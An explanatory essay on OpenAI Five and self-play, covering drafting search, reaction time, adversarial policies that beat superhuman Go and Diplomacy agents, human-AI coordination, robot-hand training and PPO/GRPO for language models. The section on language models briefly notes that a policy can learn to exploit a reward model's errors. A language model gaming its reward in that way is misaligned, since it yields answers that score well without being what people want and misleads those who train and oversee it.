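At the start of a game, the heroes are almost the only thing that differs from one match to another. OpenAI could therefore run its win predictor on the first few frames of every possible match-up. For a complete draft, the value V is the resulting estimate. For an unfinished one, the minimax search worked backwards:

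V(draft) = max over h of V(draft + h), if the program picks next

V(draft) = min over h of V(draft + h), if the opponent picks next

Here h is any hero still available. Suppose the program is choosing between two heroes, and the opponent will then make one final pick. The first hero gives the program a 70% or 50% chance of winning, depending on the opponent's pick, and the second gives it 62% or 58%. The program picks the second because its worst case is 58%, compared with 50% for the first.

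In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning started at 52.8% and rose to 65.1% after OG's first pick. OG's next two picks raised it further, and its last two matched the drafting program's top choices. These estimates assume that OpenAI Five plays both teams, so they could be wrong for heroes that people play differently. Berner and colleagues give Riki, one of OG's picks, as an example. Even so, OG had to rely on experience to draft from an unfamiliar hero pool, while the program had an estimate for every possible draft.

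With all 117 heroes, there would be about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ pairs of teams, 4.6 billion times as many as with 17 heroes and too many for OpenAI to list. A program could still draft by exploring only the most promising picks. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports that Tencent did this with Monte Carlo tree search for *Honor of Kings*, a similar mobile game.

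### Sight and reaction time

At every step, OpenAI Five received all the information a human player is allowed to see directly from the game, including the exact health of every visible unit on the map. Its opponents had to look at a screen, moving the camera and clicking on units to find the same information. One player in the Reddit Q&A objected that calculating the exact damage of three spells is arithmetic rather than strategy.

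The interface also put the program at a disadvantage in places, because OpenAI had not passed on everything the game displays. The team took a long time to realise that the program's heroes could not attack one hero's homing missile because the input did not include it. Berner and colleagues do not think the interface differences significantly biased the matches. Their view seems more convincing for slow decisions, such as which lane to defend, than for fights, where a person cannot watch ten heroes at once.

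Reaction time was a more obvious problem at first. In June 2018, the program could respond in about 80 milliseconds. OpenAI had raised this to about 200 by The International, and the final version averaged 217. The delay arose because the program read the game on every fourth frame, and its response to one reading took effect only at the next. An event could happen anywhere between two readings, so the response came 5 to 8 frames later, with an average of 6.5. At 30 frames a second, that range is 167 to 267 milliseconds.

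People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a simple visual signal in a laboratory, which is similar to the program's average, but Berner and colleagues say that people probably react more slowly during a Dota 2 game. A player first has to notice the event among many others and decide how to respond, whereas the program's delay was the same in every situation.

An OpenAI team member posting as nadipity thought the program's real advantage was that it was never surprised. When a human and the program raced for something both expected, such as a rune about to appear, the human almost always won. The program had the edge when an enemy suddenly appeared from the fog. Nadipity suggested that a fairer rule would slow the program's response to unexpected events. Irpan thought that in the OG match, OpenAI Five looked like a player with very good but no longer superhuman mechanical skills, though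 some of its success in fights may still have come from speed and sight.

### Could it have learned the other heroes?

OpenAI responded to complaints about the hero pool mainly with an experiment, in which it trained agents from scratch with pools of different sizes and measured how quickly they improved. Early in training, agents with 80 heroes improved about 0.8 times as fast as agents with 17. Berner and colleagues infer that an agent trained with 80 heroes at Rerun's scale would need about 20% more time to become equally good.

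To make the comparison fair, OpenAI tested every agent in games with the same five heroes. The results therefore show only that practising with 80 heroes did little harm to an agent's play with those five, not how well it played the other 75. The runs also covered only early training, and the pool of 80 left out heroes that summon or copy units.

OpenAI had less success when it tried to add heroes to the main system. It trained for several weeks with pools of up to 25, and the system's play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of players. That play was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match. OpenAI suggested several explanations, which it did not test: the network might be too small, the new heroes might need better-matched opponents, or they might need more time to catch up with heroes the network had trained on for months.

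*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a Tencent agent for a related game, *Honor of Kings*, that could play 40 heroes, a larger pool than OpenAI Five's. Tencent first trained several "teacher" networks, each on a fixed match-up of ten heroes, and then trained a single "student" network on random line-ups from the whole pool. Each teacher had a much simpler task than OpenAI Five, which trained on random line-ups from the start.

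*Honor of Kings* is also easier than Dota 2, with a smaller map, shorter games, and fewer spells and items. Tencent's result makes it more likely that OpenAI could have gone well beyond 17 heroes, perhaps with a different training schedule, but 40 is only about a third of that game's heroes.

### Why a high win rate can hide a weakness

A win rate is an average over the opponents who happened to play. Suppose a share s_k of them use strategy k, which beats the program with probability b_k. Then

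average loss rate = Σ s_k b_k

worst-case loss rate = max b_k

If one team in 500 knows a strategy that beats the program 90% of the time and no other team ever wins, the program wins 99.8% of its games. But any other team that learns the strategy can also beat it 90% of the time. Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent can gain against a player than against perfect play.

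In theory, self-play can remove such weaknesses, because idealised versions provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, where no opponent can gain by changing strategy. Real training covers only a tiny part of a large game, so it can stop well short of that equilibrium. In April 2019, a reader in gwern's thread could still write that finding flaws in AlphaGo had proved impossible, and suggested that its search through possible moves protected it.

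Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that search was not enough to protect a self-play program from exploitation. They targeted KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which also learned by self-play. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

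The adversary played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. It beat KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. The attack still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. It also worked against other superhuman Go programs, and a human expert could learn it and win consistently without computer help.

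Amateurs can easily learn to defend against the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

| Defence | Result against new adversaries |
|---|---|
| Start some training games from positions typical of the attack | A new version of the ring attack won 56% of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move |
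| Alternate between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds | A fresh adversary won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's training compute |
| Replace the network with a vision transformer, a different design | The ring attack still worked |

The defended programs learned to beat the attacks they had trained against but not close variants of them. Since changing the network's design did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent and its copy misjudge the same positions, so neither punishes the other's mistake, and the training games do little to correct it. Searching more positions gave partial protection. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, one attack's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched sixteen times as many positions. OpenAI Five did not search, so it lacked this protection.

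Later work has found similar weaknesses in other games. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), adversaries won about 100% of games against each of four strong agents for competitive Pokémon. The best agent could win games against a player who had qualified for the world championships, but strong players learned to beat it after enough games. Its training included imitating human games, but this did not prevent the problem. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adversaries beat one fighting-game agent in more than 90% of matches. People could also beat the tested agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

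Straka and Schmid's Generals.io agent is a more encouraging case. They report that it stayed at the top of the public ladder for two months, so people had much longer to study it than they had with OpenAI Five in the Arena. But players on a ladder don't search for weaknesses as thoroughly as an adversary trained to find them.

Berner and colleagues do not report training an adversary against OpenAI Five. The closest equivalent was the Arena, where players had only four days, could not run the network themselves, and had to use the same 17 heroes. An adversary with millions of practice games might have found simpler or more reliable ways to win than the team that won ten games.

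## In which problems does self-play without human data work?

The conjecture by Berner and colleagues covers any "zero-sum two-team continuous environment" that can run in parallel at very large scale. The most important condition is that there are two sides and one side's gain is the other's loss. Without it, an agent can play perfectly with its own copies and badly with people. Continuity matters less, since self-play has also mastered turn-based games such as Go. Parallel simulation mostly affects the price, and Sokota and colleagues needed only a few thousand dollars for Stratego.

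### Why two-sided contests suit self-play

Suppose a team can attack one of two towers, and the enemy can defend only one. The top tower is worth 2 points and the bottom tower 1, but attacking a defended tower earns nothing.

| | Enemy defends top | Enemy defends bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Attack top | 0 | 2 |
| Attack bottom | 1 | 0 |

If the team attacks the top with probability p, it earns 1 − p on average when the enemy defends the top and 2p when the enemy defends the bottom. These are equal when p = 1/3, and the team then averages 2/3 whatever the enemy does. With any other p, the enemy can hold the team's average below 2/3. At p = 1/2, for example, an enemy who always defends the top holds it to 1/2.

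The team can find this strategy without knowing anything about the enemy's habits. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a strategy:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

Here x and y are the players' strategies, including random mixtures of actions, and u is the first player's average payoff. In a balanced game the equilibrium value of u is zero, so a player using an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against anyone. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) credit this property for the success of self-play without human data in chess, Go, poker and Dota 2 in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They write that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

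Dota 2 has ten players, but Bakhtin and colleagues treat it as a two-player game because teammates share all their information. OpenAI Five doesn't quite fit this description because its replicas sampled their actions separately. A single player could choose at random to send all five heroes to the top one time in three and to the bottom otherwise, but the replicas could not.

The guarantee also applies only at equilibrium, and a program can become superhuman long before reaching it. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed this with DORA, a program that learned a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy with no human data and no shaped rewards. Both players command armies and fleets around Europe, writing orders for all their units and revealing them simultaneously.

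The possible combinations of orders are far too many to list, so DORA's network proposes a limited set. The program calculates an approximate equilibrium among these proposals, then looks for improvements by changing the orders of neighbouring units. DORA scored 87% in 26 games against top players, or 78% adjusted for luck, although the players could practise against it without limit beforehand. Yet an adversary trained against a frozen copy of DORA won 90.5% of its games.

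### An opponent that keeps up

A fixed opponent eventually becomes useless for training. Balduzzi and colleagues explain this with the Elo model, in which an agent with skill f_v beats one with skill f_w with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−α(f_v − f_w)))

where α is a positive constant. A small gain in skill raises P in proportion to P(1 − P). Against an equal opponent, this is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Against an opponent the agent already beats 99% of the time, it is 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01, so the same improvement changes the result only about 4% as much. The figure is the same for an opponent that wins 99% of the time, which is why a beginner would learn little from playing only champions.

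Self-play keeps P close to one half throughout training, so the difficulty rises with the agent's skill and nobody has to design a series of harder tasks. The calculation covers only the reward for winning, but OpenAI Five could still learn something from its shaped rewards in a lopsided game.

### When progress goes in circles

An evenly matched opponent helps only if beating it means the agent has improved, which is not the case in a cyclic game such as rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two almost purely cyclic games based on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide their forces among several battlefields. Self-play did far worse than methods that trained each new agent against a calculated mixture of earlier ones.

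*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) argues that games people enjoy have a structure more helpful to self-play. It pictures a game's strategies as a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of styles that beat one another in cycles. The top is widest at middling skill and narrows toward the best play, where the result depends less on style.

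Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that the wide part can be enormous. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss are still possible. One can then construct about 2ⁿ strategies that each begin by signalling an identity number. After reading the opponent's number, each strategy plays to win or lose according to a fixed table, which can arrange all the strategies in a cycle where each beats the next. They calculated that n is at least 1,000 for Go and at least 36,000 for ten minutes of Dota 2. People would never play such strategies, but a learning algorithm that only has to beat certain opponents could end up with equally pointless ones.

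Researchers tested how many opponents an agent needs by sampling about 1,000 strategies from each of several games, including Connect Four and Go on a three-by-three board. A simple learner kept a population of these strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest one that beat the population on average. With a small population, the learner kept cycling through strategies without improving. Above a critical size, it almost always reached the best strategies. That size varied by game, from one in a game without cycles to no sufficient size in a purely cyclic game.

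This suggests that an agent with more prior knowledge needs less variety in its opponents. An agent that begins by imitating people, or that searches through possible moves, starts at a higher skill level, where it has fewer styles of play to cope with. OpenAI Five started from random parameters and trained against a fairly simple mixture of current and past versions of itself. Its success suggests that cycles in the restricted version of Dota 2 were manageable, although Czarnecki and colleagues did not measure them.

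However, this picture is too optimistic about the highest skill levels. An adversary trained against the Go program KataGo beats it but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. A superhuman player can therefore still be part of a cycle with an opponent that is weak against everyone else.

### What human games added

The amount of human data in successful game programs varies widely, even among two-sided games.

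| System | Game | Human games used in training | Other help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | imitation, then self-play | search | beat the best human players |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Go, then also chess and shogi | none | search | surpassed AlphaGo and leading chess programs |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | imitation and strategy statistics | a league of varied opponents | above 99.8% of ranked players |
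| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 with 17 heroes | purchase statistics only | shaped rewards and scripts | beat the world champions |
| DORA | two-player Diplomacy | none | search | beat top players |

Go offers the clearest comparison because DeepMind built successful programs both with and without human games. AlphaGo Zero, which used none, won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. According to Berner and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero replaced imitation with search during training. The network proposes moves, the search examines where they lead, and the move it selects is usually better than the network's first guess. The network is then trained toward the search's results. Search thus provides examples to learn from, as expert games did for AlphaGo, but it needs a simulator that can quickly try out continuations.

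StarCraft II was a harder case. In this strategy game, players build an economy and an army and control up to hundreds of units. AlphaStar did not use search. DeepMind (2019) first trained it to imitate recorded games, and this version beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time, roughly the level of a gold-ranked human player. DeepMind's David Silver said the team used imitation because of the exploration problem, since finding good strategies from scratch would be like looking for a needle in a haystack.

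AlphaStar then improved through reinforcement learning in a league, which *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes as a diverse set of continually adapting strategies and counter-strategies. Some members, called exploiters, trained mainly to expose weaknesses in the main agents, which reduced the risk of agents cycling through the same strategies without improving. The league still depended on human games, because DeepMind (2019) started it only with agents that had already learned by imitating them.

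The Register reported that in blind online matches, the version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation ranked in the top 16% of players. A version from halfway through the subsequent reinforcement learning reached the top 0.5%, and the final version the top 0.15%. These figures measure how much reinforcement learning added to imitation, not how well the same system would have done without human games. However, DeepMind's researchers called human data critical to good performance, and the review *AI and Wargaming* notes that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only when training started from human demonstrations.

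OpenAI Five may have been able to do without human data partly because people had already made some of the hardest decisions for it. Berner and colleagues point out that OpenAI scripted item purchases, while AlphaStar handled comparable decisions, such as the order in which to construct buildings, by training on statistics from human replays. OpenAI also rewarded its heroes for earning gold and destroying towers during the game. OpenAI Five also practiced for much longer than any single AlphaStar agent. According to *AI and Wargaming*, it experienced 45,000 years of play, compared with up to 200 for each AlphaStar agent, although AlphaStar's league contained many agents.

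In these games, human data mainly reduces the amount of training an agent needs. It gives the agent useful strategies that it could in principle have found by itself, with enough practice or a better way of exploring. To cooperate with people, however, an agent also needs some facts about them that it cannot learn through self-play.

### A game with two conventions

Two cooks in a ring-shaped kitchen each choose a direction to walk. If both go clockwise, they earn 10 points together. If both go counterclockwise, they take a longer route and earn 8. If they choose different directions, they collide and earn nothing.

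In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself that goes clockwise with probability p. Going clockwise earns 10p on average and going counterclockwise earns 8(1 − p), so clockwise is better whenever p is above 4/9. An agent that starts out going clockwise 50% of the time will therefore learn always to go clockwise, while one that starts at 40% will learn always to go counterclockwise. Both results are Nash equilibria, since neither cook can gain by changing direction alone.

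Now suppose that 90% of people go counterclockwise.

| What the agent learned | Average score with its copy | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Always clockwise | 10 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| Always counterclockwise | 8 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |

The agent that scores better in training does much worse with people. More self-play cannot correct this, because the clockwise agent already earns the maximum in every training game. Training lacks the 90% figure, which has to come from people or from a good guess about them.

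A partner's mistakes also lower an agent's score, whereas an opponent's mistakes raise it. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples. In the competitive one, an agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because its human opponent chooses badly. In the cooperative one, it expects 8 but gets 1 because its human partner chooses badly.

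They tested the difference in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. They used PPO to train some agents by self-play and others to work with a model that imitated people. For each of five kitchens, they recorded about 16 games between people and split the recordings into two groups. They used one group to build the training model and the other to build a second model that stood in for a human partner. The self-play agents scored very well with their copies but far worse with the stand-in. The agents trained with a model of people did much better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

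Carroll and colleagues then paired 60 people with the agents. The agents trained with the human model did better than the alternatives in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. Their advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the people gave way.

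Instead of using human recordings, it may also help to train an agent with partners that follow many different conventions, so that human behaviour is less unfamiliar to it. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in a ring-shaped kitchen. Only CoMeDi, the agent trained this way, scored significantly above 3.25, the average score with an expert human partner.

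Training with a variety of partners helps an agent work with people only if those partners cover what people want to do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which a person wants to make tomato soup, but the agent keeps adding onions and ruins the orders. The agent had trained with a pool of self-play partners that had all learned to make onion soup, the best choice under the game's rewards. To prepare the agent for people, its designers would also have to include partners with preferences that earn less reward.

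### Seven players, no opponent to aim at

Full Diplomacy, which has seven players, shows that a game being zero-sum is not enough for self-play without human data to work. One player's gain is still the others' loss, but almost nobody can win without temporary allies. The "no-press" version bans messages, so players can signal their intentions only through moves. An order to support another unit works only if it matches that unit's move exactly, so two willing allies can still fail if they expect different attacks.

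In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained DORA to play the seven-player game Diplomacy without human data. They tested one copy against six copies of SearchBot, a program built from human games. Equal players would each score 1/7, or 14.3%, on average. DORA scored 11.0%, but a single SearchBot playing against six copies of DORA scored 1.1%. DORA had apparently become very good at a style of Diplomacy that did not fit with SearchBot's human-like style.

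The styles DORA learned also depended on chance. When the researchers repeated the training from a different random start, each version scored poorly against six copies of the other (7.5% and 3.2%). As in the kitchen example, the two runs may have settled on different conventions. More self-play of the same kind would therefore not necessarily bring the program closer to human play.

Starting from human games is not always enough either, because self-play can drift away from them. The 2022 study therefore added a penalty that remained throughout training. If u is the reward the agent expects from its policy π, the agent maximises

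u(π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

Here τ is a policy that imitates people, KL measures how far π departs from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected reward for action a, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose people choose a familiar order with an expected score of 0.50 90% of the time, and an unusual order with an expected score of 0.60 the other 10%. With λ = 0.1, the agent chooses the familiar order 77% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it almost always chooses the unusual one. The new program, Diplodocus, used a range of λ values to model other players and a low λ to choose its own moves, so it could look for strong moves while expecting the others to act roughly like people.

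The researchers organised 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one anonymous program. The table compares the four programs, ranked among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

| Program | Use of human data | Rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | penalty for departing from human play | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | the same, with some weaker penalties | 3 | 26% |
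| BRBot | trained to do well against imitations of people | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | none | 32 | 13% |

DORA was about average, so self-play still taught it a good deal about the game. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error, about four percentage points for most of these scores, are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between DORA and the other three programs is more convincing, and it fits the results against other programs. In those games, a version that started from human games and then trained without a penalty scored only 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

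Bakhtin and colleagues note that AlphaStar had used a similar penalty, though to make exploration easier rather than to predict partners, as in Diplodocus. Games with more than two players do not always require such predictions. For example, self-play has also worked in six-player poker, where the players have much less reason to cooperate.

### OpenAI Five's human teammates

OpenAI Five also played alongside people. At the April 2019 event, the commentators Sheever and Blitz played on one team and Capitalist and ODPixel on the other, with the program controlling the remaining heroes on both sides. OpenAI had considered such a match for The International in 2018 but assumed it would require special training. The OpenAI team was "very surprised" by how well it worked without any.

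The evidence that the program was a good partner for people consists mostly of impressions. OpenAI reported that testers felt supported and enjoyed the games. Sheever said that one of the program's heroes had given its life for her and seemed to trust that she knew what she was doing. OpenAI gave no win rates for mixed teams and no comparison with teams of people. The match result doesn't show whether the program was a good partner either, because it played on both sides.

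Carroll and colleagues suggest that teams of humans and the program may have succeeded in Dota 2 because the program's individual skill made up for poor coordination. A useful test would compare three heroes controlled by the program with three equally skilled human players, each group joining the same two people. If the team with the program won less often, the program would probably be worse at cooperating than the human players. Testers could also compare different human partners, since some people may adapt to the program more easily than others.

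Such a partner's mistakes may also matter less in Dota 2. Many decisions, such as attacking a weakened enemy, are good whatever the teammates do, and a hero that misjudges where the others are going can often change course within seconds. The results of the cooperative Dota 2 games therefore don't contradict the failures in *Overcooked* and Diplomacy, where players often have to make matching choices.

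### Learning without an opponent

Many problems have neither a partner nor an opponent. Collecting diamonds in Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, is a well-known example. The player has to cut wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron, make an iron pickaxe and dig deep underground. Random play almost never completes this sequence, and there is no improving opponent to break it into manageable challenges.

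OpenAI's Video PreTraining, from 2022, learned much of the sequence of steps for making diamond tools in Minecraft by imitating about 70,000 hours of online video of people playing. It then improved through reinforcement learning until it could make the tools. DreamerV3, described in *Nature* in 2025, learned to collect diamonds without any human data. It built a model of how the game responds to actions and trained its policy on sequences that this model predicted, which let it learn much more from each hour of real play.

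DreamerV3 still had help from human knowledge, because its designers rewarded it for reaching each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond. The milestones broke the task into smaller steps, as improving opponents do in self-play, but people could list them only because they already knew how to get a diamond. Later in 2025, its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to collect diamonds by training on recordings of human play, without practising in the game. This approach would be most useful for tasks where practice is slow, expensive or dangerous.

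## Did the same recipe work for robots and language models?

Practice is slow and expensive for robots, because a robot hand wears out and cannot run faster than real time. OpenAI therefore trained in simulation, using the reinforcement learning system it had built for Dota 2. OpenAI introduced Dactyl in July 2018, a month after announcing OpenAI Five. Dactyl is a program that turns a block in the palm of a human-like robot hand.

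OpenAI's robot hand, Dactyl, was trained with the same algorithms and training code as OpenAI Five, but with "a different model architecture, environment, and hyperparameters", according to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018). In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) write that they used OpenAI Five's implementation of PPO "without any modifications". The hand's network learned from scratch rather than starting from the trained Dota 2 network, and it did not use self-play because it had no opponent.

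### Turning a block

About twelve times a second, Dactyl's network received the positions of the five fingertips and the block, and chose how far to move each joint. If d_t is the angle between the block's current orientation and the target, the reward at each step was

r_t = d_t − d_{t+1}

Turning the block back and forth earned the hand no net reward because the gains and losses cancelled. Ignoring discounting, an intermediate reward of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. OpenAI Five's reward for gold did not have this form. The hand also received a reward of 5 for reaching a target and a penalty of 20 for dropping the block.

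No simulator reproduces rubber fingertips and slipping surfaces exactly, so a policy trained in one simulation may fail on the real hand. OpenAI therefore trained the policy in many slightly different simulations. For each attempt, it multiplied friction by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3, multiplied the weights of the block and the hand's parts by random factors between 0.5 and 1.5, and varied many other properties. OpenAI had randomized OpenAI Five's training games for a similar reason.

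The score in each test on the real hand was the number of targets it reached before it dropped the block or ran out of time, up to a maximum of 50. With randomisation, the median was 13 when motion trackers located the block and 11.5 when cameras did. Without randomisation, the median was 0 and the best attempt reached 6. In simulation, the hand learned to turn the block after about 3 years of simulated experience without randomisation, but needed about 100 years with full randomisation. Rapid produced those 100 years in 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and 8 GPUs, a small fraction of the hardware OpenAI Five used.

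Adding memory, in the form of an LSTM, also roughly doubled the number of rotations the policy achieved in simulation. With memory, the policy can use the first few movements to estimate how heavy or slippery the block is and adjust the grip.

### Solving a Rubik's cube

A Rubik's cube is much harder to handle because its faces can jam or turn by accident. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for several months on 64 GPUs and 29,440 CPU cores. The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience, more than a quarter of OpenAI Five's total.

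An existing program, Kociemba's solver, chose the sequence of moves to solve the puzzle, and the network learned only to carry them out. Each move was either a quarter turn of the top face or a flip that brought another face to the top.

The main new technique was automatic domain randomisation. Training began in a single simulation, and whenever the policy performed well enough, the system widened the range of a property such as the cube's size or friction. The task therefore became harder as the hand improved, much as OpenAI Five faced stronger opponents as it improved. On the simpler block task, policies trained this way improved faster than those trained on a wide range of simulations from the start.

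Akkaya and colleagues gave each policy ten attempts at scrambling a solved cube with the same 43 moves, including 26 quarter turns. Scrambling the cube is as hard for the hand as solving it, and easier to set up. Cameras always located the cube, but in most tests, sensors inside it measured the angles of its faces.

| Training | How the system measured the faces | Average moves completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
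|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed randomisation, about two weeks | sensors | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic randomisation, about two weeks | sensors | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Automatic randomisation, several months | sensors | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Automatic randomisation, several months, widest range | sensors | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| The same policy as in the row above | cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

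OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) reports that, using the cube with sensors, the hand succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that take 15 quarter turns to undo and 20% of the time on those that take 26. These rates are imprecise, since a hand that succeeds in two of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Solving the cube at all still took unusual dexterity. Dmitry Berenson, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, said in MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube* that turning the cube's parts is much harder than turning a block.

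The project's researchers also tested what the LSTM's memory contributed, which Berner and colleagues left open for OpenAI Five. In simulation, the hand took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip and about 4 seconds for later ones. When they erased the LSTM's memory partway through an attempt, the flips slowed down and then sped up again. The network had been storing information about how that particular cube and hand behaved.

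The robot results support OpenAI's view that PPO and large-scale simulation were general tools, but they provide little evidence about self-play. The robot hand also had to work in the real world, which its simulator only approximated, whereas OpenAI Five played its matches in the same software it had trained in.

### PPO in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy. The prompt and the text so far are the observation, the next token is the action, and a complete answer is an episode.

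The first major use of PPO in language models was to make their answers closer to what people want. No program can check whether an answer is helpful, so people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. PPO then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, led the work of this kind behind ChatGPT, according to *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026).

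OpenAI Five started from random parameters, whereas a language model has already learned to continue human text through pretraining before reinforcement learning begins. A policy that chose randomly among 100,000 tokens would produce any particular ten-token sentence once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average, so it would almost never write anything worth rewarding. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the model's pretrained behaviour, like the one that kept the Diplomacy program Diplodocus close to human play.

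The reward is also less reliable. In Dota 2 the game's code determines who won, but a reward model only estimates what people would prefer, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the last stage of training the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the final 400, because longer use could lead the model to exploit them.

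### Checkable answers and GRPO

Rewards in mathematics and programming are closer to Dota 2's. A program can compare a final answer with the correct one or run the model's code on test cases. Training on such rewards produced the "reasoning" models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. DeepSeek trained one of the best-documented examples, R1-Zero, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a simplified version of PPO.

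GRPO removes the value function. In PPO, that function is usually a network about as large as the language model itself, and it has to predict from a half-written answer whether the final result will be correct. This is difficult when the model may later find a mistake and change course. GRPO instead has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

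Here r_i is the reward for answer i, A_i is its advantage, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped ratio to make the tokens in correct answers more likely and those in wrong answers less likely.

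Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a useless step in a correct solution gets as much credit as the decisive one. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. OpenAI Five could not easily have used this method, because it would have had to play many games from the same starting point and give every action in a game the same credit.

PPO can still work for reasoning, but not with the settings that suited Dota 2. Guo and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the value OpenAI Five used, but came close with λ at 1, which leaves out the value function's estimates for later steps. Those estimates were probably the main problem.

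### What R1-Zero learned from people

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. In each step, it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in total over the training run. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek eventually allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens, more than three times the number of decisions in a 45-minute game of Dota 2.

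Guo and colleagues call this "pure reinforcement learning" because this stage included no examples of how to reason. R1-Zero checked its work and tried alternative approaches without being told to. But DeepSeek had trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including much mathematics and code. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. People had also written most of the questions in DeepSeek's training set for reasoning, which included 26,000 mathematics problems from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming problems and 22,000 science questions, all with answers or tests.

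R1-Zero is therefore more like AlphaGo and AlphaStar, which imitated people before improving through reinforcement learning, than like OpenAI Five. Guo and colleagues suggest that pretraining let the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out the good ones.

### Self-play for language models

Later projects tried to do without human-written questions. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a single model to invent programming tasks and solve them. The model has to work out what a program outputs for a given input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the code to check each answer, so the tasks need no human answer key.

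To keep the tasks useful, the system tests each one on the solver several times. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise

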